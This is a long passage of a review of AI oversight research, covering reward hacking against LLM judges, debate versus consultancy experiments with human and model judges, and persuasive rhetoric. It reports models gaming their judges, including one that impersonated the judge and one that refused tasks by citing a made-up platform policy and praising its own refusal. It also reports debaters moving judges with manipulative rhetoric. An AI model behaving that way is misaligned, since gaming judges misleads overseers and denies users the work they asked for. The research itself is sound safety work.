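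The biggest limitation of best-of-*n* is that it treats each question separately. A model can't discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, as Kenton and colleagues' baseline model seems to have done when it learned to impersonate the judge. Selection also can't produce an answer that the model would almost never write. A protocol that fails under selection is probably not worth training with, but one that passes could still fail during training.

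### The quality of the judge and the gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be worst when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether hacking depends on this gap in ability or just on how good the judge is. Weakening a judge changes both, so Wang used a crossed design: two models each train against several judges, and half of the judges train both models. This produces model-judge pairs with similar gaps but different judges.

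Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The smaller model trained against seven judges and the larger against five. Wang ran each of the 12 pairings two to four times. The judges saw the problem and the solution and answered yes or no without reasoning.

The measure of a judge's quality was its AUC before training, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The depth of hacking was

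(*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *F*<sub>0</sub>)

where *F*<sub>0</sub> is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and *F* is the share it accepts late in training. A judge that goes from accepting 20 percent of wrong answers to 60 percent has a depth of 0.5.

Results for the smaller model, whose accuracy started at 33 percent:

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after training | Depth of hacking |
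|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68%, 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 62%, 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 60%, 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 59%, 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 60%, 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57%, 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47%, 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

The hacks were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The best judge accepted the solution. An experimenter who looked only for strange text would miss this kind of hacking.

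Averaged over runs, no pair's accuracy on new problems rose by more than four points at any stage. To check whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the answer key. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one's gain of 2.2 points was within the margin of error. The judges therefore may not be the reason the smaller model failed to improve. The weak judges almost certainly did cause its collapse, since nothing similar happened with the answer key.

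The models did appear to improve, but only in the answers they wrote during training. Those answers vary at random, and Wang found that training mostly reduced the variation, so the models gave their usual answer more often. Training with the answer key had the same effect. To find out whether a judge has taught a model anything, experimenters should therefore compare the model's most likely answers before and after training.

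Across the 12 pairs, hacking tended to be shallower when the judge was better (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the gap in ability was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data don't clearly show that depth is more closely related to the judge's quality than to the gap.

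The reason lies in how Wang measured the gap:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(model's accuracy)

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). There were only two models, so the last term has only two values. Among the pairs that share a model, ranking by the gap gives exactly the same order as ranking by the judge's AUC. Only comparisons between the two models can distinguish the explanations, and adding more judges would not help much. Experimenters would need more models with a wider range of abilities.

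One comparison that Wang specified in advance is evidence against the gap as an explanation of speed. The smaller model with the 3B Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40, and the larger model with the 7B Qwen judge had a gap of 1.49. The first pair reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the second. If a judge's lead over the model protected it, the first pair should have taken longer.

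However, nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the model they judged, whereas oversight research is about judges weaker than the model. The one smaller judge had 0.6 billion parameters to the model's 1.5 billion, but it solved about as many problems as the model. We don't yet know whether the gap matters once the model is clearly better than the judge.

### When a model supplies the ground truth

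Writing and advice have no answer key, so experimenters sometimes use a strong model's verdicts instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as its "gold-standard" judge. This model scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training other models, and gpt-oss-120b assessed the trained models' responses.

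Models trained by judges that didn't reason showed the usual pattern, with most eventually getting the highest possible score from their training judges while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Models trained by the reasoning judges also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but once the researchers read the responses, this no longer looked like a success.

The most successful model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse requests. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it cited a made-up platform policy against writing text and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its responses, and all of them used this strategy. Even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it, gpt-oss-120b still approved the refusals.

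The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a different test, the creative-writing part of the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent.

A static test of agreement with gpt-oss-120b would not have predicted which judges would give this result. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason scored 85.9. Yet only training with the smaller judge produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Another 4-billion-parameter judge also reasoned but had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. It scored almost the same for agreement, 85.1, but gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the models trained with it. A likely explanation is that a judge that copies another's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the same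 tricks work on both.

High scores from a gold-standard model therefore show only that the model approves. Low scores are more informative, because if the gold-standard model's scores fall while the training judge's rise, at least one of them is wrong, and the experimenter knows to look more closely. Likewise, the more powerful judge that Kenton and colleagues would use to check training on fuzzy tasks could expose a failure but not rule one out. Choosing a checker from another company might not be enough, since a trick learned against other models also worked on GPT-4.1. Someone also has to read a sample of the highest-scoring responses.

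The length of training matters too, because a judge that works well in a short run might fail in a longer one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, apparently once the models had found an effective strategy. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps.

### Damage that an overall score hides

Even with a real answer key, a model's overall accuracy can hide how training with a judge changed the model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, half a point for "I don't know", and nothing for an answer the judge rejected. Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the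 answer.

The judges were too lenient at first, so the researchers made them stricter. One judge gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because its new threshold was about 98 percent. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers then tested the model on other former states that had not come up in training. It refused to name 98 percent of the capitals it had known before, but still named the capitals of present-day countries.

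To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With none of the 12 rejected, the Llama model refused to name 31 percent of the former capitals it had been able to name. With four rejected it refused 85 percent, and with all 12 rejected it refused 97 percent. The Llama model trained by strict judges could still name the capitals, and gave the right one about 95 percent of the time when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

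The problem did not show up in the usual totals. The researchers trained a comparison group of models with a grader that rejected answers at random, which made them say "I don't know" as often as the models trained by the judges. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained models declined to answer 25.5 that they knew the answer to, and the comparison models declined 26.6. The two groups differed in which questions they declined, so an experimenter would have to break the results down by subject to notice the problem.

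Mistakes about single answers did much less harm. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model tended to memorise it for that question, but this had little effect on its answers to new questions. Correct verdicts didn't carry over much either. Models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most.

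Yue and Vance then removed the judge. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its earlier attempts gave, and for abstaining when those attempts disagreed. On new questions, this worked as well on average as training with the answer key. It would be a useful control in other training experiments, because if a model improves just as much without a judge, its improvement with one is not evidence that the judge's verdicts were any good.

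Using several judges did not stop the models from refusing questions about former capitals that they could answer before training. The researchers trained both models on the majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, and one model still refused 85 percent of these questions and the other 95 percent, because the judges doubted the same answers.

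## Experiments that compare human and language-model judges

Nearly all the judges in these training experiments were language models. Whether the results apply to people depends on how well a model can stand in for a person, and only a few researchers have given the same judging task to both.

### What a stand-in has to reproduce

Experimenters use a stand-in judge to find out whether a protocol helps and which protocol helps most. The effect of a protocol is

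effect = accuracy with the protocol − accuracy without it

A valid stand-in should show about the same effect as people would and should rank protocols in the same order. Its accuracy can differ from theirs, since a model that scored five points higher than people under every condition would still give the right effects and ranking.

It is easier to check how often the stand-in and a person give the same verdict, but high agreement doesn't guarantee even the right ranking. Suppose that people and a stand-in judge 100 two-choice questions under each of two protocols:

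| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People are right on | 75 | 65 |
| Stand-in disagrees with people on | 10 that people got right | 10 that people got wrong |
| Stand-in is right on | 65 | 75 |

The stand-in agrees with people on 90 percent of the questions under both protocols, but it makes consultancy look ten points better than debate when consultancy is really ten points worse. In general, the difference a stand-in shows between two protocols can be wrong by as much as the sum of its two disagreement rates. To guarantee the right ranking in this example, the stand-in would have to agree with people on more than 95 percent of the questions under each protocol.

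A model can be a good stand-in for people even if its agreement with them is low. If a model were as accurate as people under both protocols but its mistakes were independent of theirs, it would agree with them on about 63 percent of the debates and 55 percent of the consultancies. An experiment using that model would still find the right difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy.

Most studies that validate model judges measure only how closely their scores match people's. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) shows that correlation, a common test of this, is not enough, because a model that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 can still correlate highly with people. In the study, 54 models and three human annotators scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. The study also used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance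 would produce. Of the 36 models with a correlation of at least 0.80, only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Because the models and annotators all had the correct answers, the study can't show how a judge would respond to a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) came closer to debate judging in *Debatable Intelligence*. They asked 23 models to rate 631 speeches on controversial topics. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from older automated systems, some of which stitched together arguments written by people.

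The best models agreed well with human annotators, and Qwen 72B agreed with individual annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another. Larger models also ranked the sources of the speeches more like people did, but they exaggerated the differences. Qwen 72B and the human raters both gave the expert debaters about 4 on average, but Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. If the speeches were oversight protocols, a study that used Qwen in place of people would rank them correctly but greatly exaggerate the differences in their effects.

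The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than the 70B version, but the larger model ranked the speeches more like people did. A model that has passed such a test may still be unreliable on new material. Five of the best judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, but Sternlicht and colleagues had no human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches to compare with. Since speeches have no correct answers, the experiment also can't show whether a judge would get closer to the truth by hearing both sides.

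### People and models judging the same debates

In 2026, Carro and colleagues measured how a protocol affected human and language-model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten topics such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would probably choose the false statement. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no outside experts checked the pairs.

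In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and that judge's first choice served as the baseline. In consultancy, one copy of the model defended an assigned statement.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online, each for a single session, and kept 507 responses after exclusions. They first asked each person a general question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. When one group was too large, they dropped some of its responses at random.

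In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (*p* = .028). In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 people went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Eight models also judged the debates. Most of them could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt that told the judge to hold a general belief about the topic, true in half of the cases and false in the other half. This brought most models' accuracy before the debate close to 50 percent.

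Accuracy before and after a debate, in percent:

| Judge | Own beliefs | Injected beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 → 57.6* | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 53.1 → 51.3 |
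| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 63.1 → 43.8* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 → 47.5* | 44.2 → 39.8 |

An asterisk marks a change that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant (*p* = .068).

### Do people really benefit more?

In the table, GPT-5.2 improved significantly with its own beliefs, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did with injected ones. These results are exceptions to the conclusion in Carro and colleagues' title that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not. "Weaker" here means only weaker than Claude Opus 4.5.

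The title also compares people with models, but Carro and colleagues never directly test the difference between the two, even in their appendices. They report a significant change for people and non-significant changes for most models. But if one group gains ten points with *p* = .04 and another gains eight with *p* = .08, we have no reason to think the groups differ. To show a difference, they would have to test one group's gain against the other's.

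The published counts allow a rough version of this test. It should include more than the 92 people in the main condition, because two other groups also read a debate and gave a second answer before discussing it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent among the 105 in the other, so the headline gain, from the main condition, is the largest of the three. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, a gain of about 10 points (95 percent interval roughly 5 to 16).

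That gain is clearly different from Claude Sonnet 4's loss of 6 points, but not from GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 points with its own beliefs. It is almost identical to the 9.9 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained with injected beliefs.

Even a clear difference in gains may reflect only where the judges started. Someone who is already right can't improve. If a share *p* of judges start out right, a debate corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers, and judges abandon a share *d* of the right ones, then

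change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pd*

The change therefore falls as *p* rises, even if *c* and *d* stay the same. The percentages that Carro and colleagues published are enough to work out both rates for people and for the five larger models with their own beliefs:

| Judge | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| People (all three groups) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
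| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

All of these models except Claude Sonnet 4 corrected their mistakes at least about as often as people did, and all five abandoned right answers less often. By the formula, debate raises accuracy only if the judges' starting accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *d*). People started well below their limit of 69 percent and became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 started well above its limit of 63 percent and became less accurate. If people had started at 85 percent, with the same rates of correcting mistakes and abandoning right answers, their accuracy would have dropped to about 77 percent.

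Experts wouldn't necessarily lose eight points, because most of these people were close to guessing, and it is easier to talk someone out of a lucky guess than out of something they know. The correction rates for the models are also uncertain, because the models made few mistakes and judged each claim twice, with the arguments in a different order. Still, we can't conclude from the raw gains that people respond better to debate than these five models do.

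The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is stronger with the three small models. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, so it must have abandoned at least a third of its right answers, about twice the rate for people. Llama and Qwen had smaller losses, which were not significant when the models had their own beliefs.

Injecting beliefs sets a model judge's starting point but makes its later answers harder to interpret. Before the debate, models with injected beliefs gave an answer that fitted the belief 87 percent of the time, while people's answers fitted their real beliefs 67 percent of the time. The prompt instructed the model to respond authentically from its assigned belief, and a later prompt allowed it to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may see these instructions as conflicting. A judge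 that keeps a false belief may therefore be following the prompt, in which case its behavior is weak evidence of how it would treat a mistake of its own.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in an appendix. In one condition, a person and two models with opposite injected beliefs read a debate and then discussed it. After the debate, the people's accuracy rose from 50.5 to 54.3 percent, while the models' average accuracy rose from about 53 to 66 percent. The models then lost most of their gain in the discussion.

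The experiment is even less informative about whether stand-ins rank protocols correctly, because only Claude Sonnet 4 judged both consultancies and debates. With its own beliefs, its score fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent in consultancy and from 85.3 to 79.0 percent in debate. With injected beliefs, its score fell by 3.5 points in consultancy and 1.5 in debate. Debate did slightly better both times, as it did with people, but the differences were far too small to be significant.

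The ranking is also uncertain for people. Debate's gain across all three groups was about 13 points better than consultancy's small loss, but consultancy had only 80 people, so the interval runs from about −3 to 28. For the main debate condition alone, the difference is 19 points and the interval just excludes zero. But that group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

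### Several judges together

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent with votes weighted by confidence. Both gains were significant. Groups of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges with injected beliefs gained only about three points under either rule, which was not significant.

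Discussing the debate with each other afterward barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. For the models, the effect varied by group. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, but rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in groups of seven that mixed different models and personas.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. Among the human judges, they were: about 61 percent of all judges were right after a debate, compared with 75 percent of those with a confidence of at least 85. In the groups of models, judges with an injected false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. An experimenter who tested confidence weighting on such judges might reject a rule that works well with people.

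### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Experts had checked the answers against journal articles. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views, while the rest thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued for assigned answers and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. The judges could ask questions but could not see the sources.

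Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 56.0 percent among people with mainstream views but rose from 59.3 to 64.3 percent among sceptics. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points in the mainstream group and by about 5 in the sceptical group, where the difference was not significant.

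However, the two protocols did not have the same judges. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better and more practised group, which may explain some of debate's ten-point lead. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the consultancy group's, but careful readers might learn more from any set of arguments.

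This selection did not apply to the model judges. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B as judges without special instructions, and also tested GPT-4o with personas copied from the participants. Each persona included details such as the participant's age, education and politics, and their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In one version, the debaters also received the persona and could adapt their arguments to it.

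| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with persona | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

All five kinds of judge were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, so every stand-in gave the same ranking as people. This makes it less likely that debate's lead among people came only from choosing better judges. The size of the lead was harder to reproduce, at 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen. The comparison covers only accuracy after each session, so it can't show whether debate helped the models more than no help would have. In a separate test with debaters of different strengths, Rahman and colleagues mention only that Qwen sometimes did better after a debate than without one.

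The experiment also shows that agreement with human judges is a poor measure of a stand-in. GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 52.2 percent of consultancies, barely above chance, yet it ranked the protocols correctly. With personas, agreement rose to 64.7 percent in consultancies but fell from 67.9 to 66.1 percent in debates.

Even these last figures are less impressive than they look. Rahman and colleagues compare them with 50 percent, but two judges who are both usually right will often agree for that reason alone. If people are right in 70 percent of debates and the persona judges in 78 percent, they would agree about 61 percent of the time even if their mistakes were independent. Agreement with the personas was only about five points higher than that, and the personas moved GPT-4o's accuracy in debates further from people's. Being eight points more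 accurate than the people they imitate makes the persona judges poor substitutes for them in an experiment, though it may be a reason to use such judges for oversight, as Rahman and colleagues argue.

### What people get from an opponent

Despite their different subjects, both experiments found that debate helped people more than consultancy did because fewer of them gave up a right answer. The two protocols corrected about the same number of people who started with the wrong answer.

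| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

These rates, again calculated from the published results, make sense if people tend to believe whoever is talking. A consultant corrects them when arguing for the right answer and misleads them when arguing for the wrong one. Adding a second debater mostly keeps the first from misleading them.

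Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more weakly. With injected beliefs, it abandoned 15 percent of its right answers after a debate and 28 percent after a consultancy. With its own beliefs, the rates were 10 and 14 percent. So a language-model judge may react to a lone advocate as people do but much less strongly. If so, an experimenter who used one in place of people would underestimate how much an opponent helps.

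Other stand-ins have instead exaggerated the difference between protocols. In Khan and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 with model judges, an exaggeration similar to Qwen's. The ranking of these two protocols has therefore held up reasonably well when researchers replaced people with models, but the size of the difference has not.

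Protocols in which the AI chooses its own answer also provide some support for using language models as stand-ins for people. Recchia and colleagues found a pattern of effects in human judges similar to the one Kenton and colleagues found in weak model judges in 2024. People who saw the model's answer without any arguments typically accepted it, and it was right 75 percent of the time. But the two studies used different questions and somewhat different protocols, and any judge who mostly defers to a good model will get similar scores.

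A better test would give people and models the same transcripts under at least two protocols and compare the effects. It could use claims about events after the models' training, so that the models would start out as uncertain as people without being told what to believe. The human half would be expensive because, based on how much individual answers changed in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it would take about 380 people per protocol to measure an effect to within five points. With 92 people, the margin is about ten points.

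## Why language-model judges differ from people, and how to correct for it

Few researchers can afford to test every new protocol on several hundred people, so most will keep using language models as judges. How far they can trust the results depends on why the models judge differently from people. Some differences come from the instructions experimenters give the model, and experimenters can avoid these. They have to measure and correct for the differences that come from the model's training.

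### Models cannot forget on request

A person judging a debate about black holes usually knows little about them, but a language model has probably read the answer. To imitate a judge who knows less, experimenters often just tell the model what to believe or what to pretend not to know.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on forecasting questions. Nine models gave probabilities for about 470 events. Some events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models might remember the outcomes, and the others happened later. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. A model that could obey would have done equally well on both groups, but the instruction closed only 48 percent of the performance gap between them.

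The later events might have been harder to predict. To check, Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 on events from late 2024, which only DeepSeek-V3.2's training data could have covered. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On events that neither model's training data could have covered, the two did about equally well.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Almost 99 percent of the reasoning written by models trained to reason did not refer to anything after the cutoff, yet their remaining gap was larger than the other models'.

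Asking a model what it knows doesn't work either. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain products and organisations. They invented a twin with a similar name for each real item, such as "psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When asked, the models always denied knowing the real items. But on a seven-point scale, they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points above their twins, and hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points below theirs. Real names may sound more familiar, which could explain the higher ratings but not the lower ones.

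If a judge uses knowledge it is supposed to lack, it will do too well before the debate and leave the debate less to add. It could also start using that knowledge only during the debate, and so seem to learn an answer it already knew. Models behaved similarly in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), where they played students with a particular misconception. They dropped the misconception about as often after irrelevant feedback as after feedback that addressed it, apparently because any feedback prompted them to solve the problem again using their own knowledge.

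The prompt can also make a judge keep a false belief, which may explain a result from Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 judges with an injected false belief chose the true statement 17 percent of the time before a debate and 6 percent afterwards, even though one debater had argued for it. We can't learn from either kind of judge how a debate would affect someone who sincerely held the belief.

Some models are better than others at playing a character who lacks information given in the prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests this with characters who cannot hear or understand something the model has read. Open-weight models used the forbidden information in most of their replies, while most proprietary models left it out. However, ignoring a sentence in the prompt may be easier than ignoring something learned in training. It is safer to use questions whose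 answers the model has never been shown, or an older model that lacks the knowledge to answer them.

### Judges and debaters that make the same mistakes

Suppose an AI answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 20 wrong. A judge that would get 30 wrong on its own then checks the AI's answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will also be wrong on about six of the 20 questions the AI missed, and can catch the other 14 mistakes. If the judge is wrong on every question the AI missed, it will catch none. The judge's accuracy on its own is 70 percent in both cases, so the usual measure of a judge's ability doesn't reveal the difference.

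Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap as

similarity = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. The other term, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent:

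*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(*K* − 1)

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option and *K* is the number of options. With four options and two models at 70 percent, chance agreement is 52 percent. If the models actually agree 76 percent of the time, their similarity is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Unlike simple agreement, the measure doesn't rise just because both models are good.

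Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent correct, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B).

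The judges need not have had any preference for models like themselves, although Goel and colleagues compare them to interviewers who prefer similar candidates. A judge that believes the same wrong answer will mark it right whoever wrote it. The effect on oversight is the same either way, and choosing a judge from another company helps only if that judge makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

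The effect on an experiment depends on who chooses the answers. When the AI chooses its own answer, a judge model related to it will probably miss more of its mistakes than an equally able person would, which makes oversight look worse than it would be with people. When the experimenter assigns the answers, the judge tends to share the debaters' belief about which answer is right. That belief is usually correct, so the judge may score well for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

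### Rhetoric that moves people and models

Even a judge with the right knowledge can fall for a style of argument, and people and models may fall for different styles. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came close to testing this. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty. They then rewrote one side's arguments so that the debater kept returning to a fact from its opening statement, used technical jargon, committed a logical fallacy, or argued at greater length. They made two versions of each change for each side and kept one unchanged debate per story, for a total of 68 debates.

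The researchers analysed verdicts from 369 people, each of whom had read one debate but not the story. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant by itself. Length had the largest estimate, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason and extra facts, so some of these people may have been responding sensibly to evidence.

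Only 30 percent of the people who read a manipulated debate could say which side it favoured. Those who could chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Confidence did not predict accuracy here. Fewer than half of the most confident judges were right, although in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, confident people did better than others. Weighting votes by confidence may therefore work only for some kinds of question.

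The experiment can't show which tricks work only on people. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none of them away. They would have discarded a trick that fooled people but no model. The 8.6 points therefore measure how well tricks that work on models carry over to people.

By the same measure, the six models' verdicts shifted by about 25 points, according to a count of the published verdicts. The researchers kept only debates that had moved at least one of the six models, which alone guarantees a shift of at least 17 points, so the result doesn't mean that models are easier to manipulate than people. The researchers had planned to compare people with models but left that analysis out of the paper.

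The four unchanged debates allow a small comparison without this problem. People were right 51 percent of the time and the models 54 percent, but people sided with the first speaker in 71 percent of their verdicts and the models in only 9 of 24. This is only a hint that judges with similar accuracy can lean in opposite directions, because the same suspect's accuser always spoke first in a given story, and the judges may have been reacting to the suspects rather than to the speaking order.

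The same flaw affects another of the paper's findings, that people were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. The two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. Experimenters can avoid this by running every debate in both orders.

### Research that confirms the first answer

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know what the AI would have answered by itself. A real overseer often will, and may trust that answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation.

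In their preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, but people who had chatted with it were right only 69 percent. People who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model.

People had more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave probabilities a third time. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help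 them check its answer.

GPT-4's research questions didn't help. People were right 73 percent of the time with them and 74 percent without them. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent. On the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39 percent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

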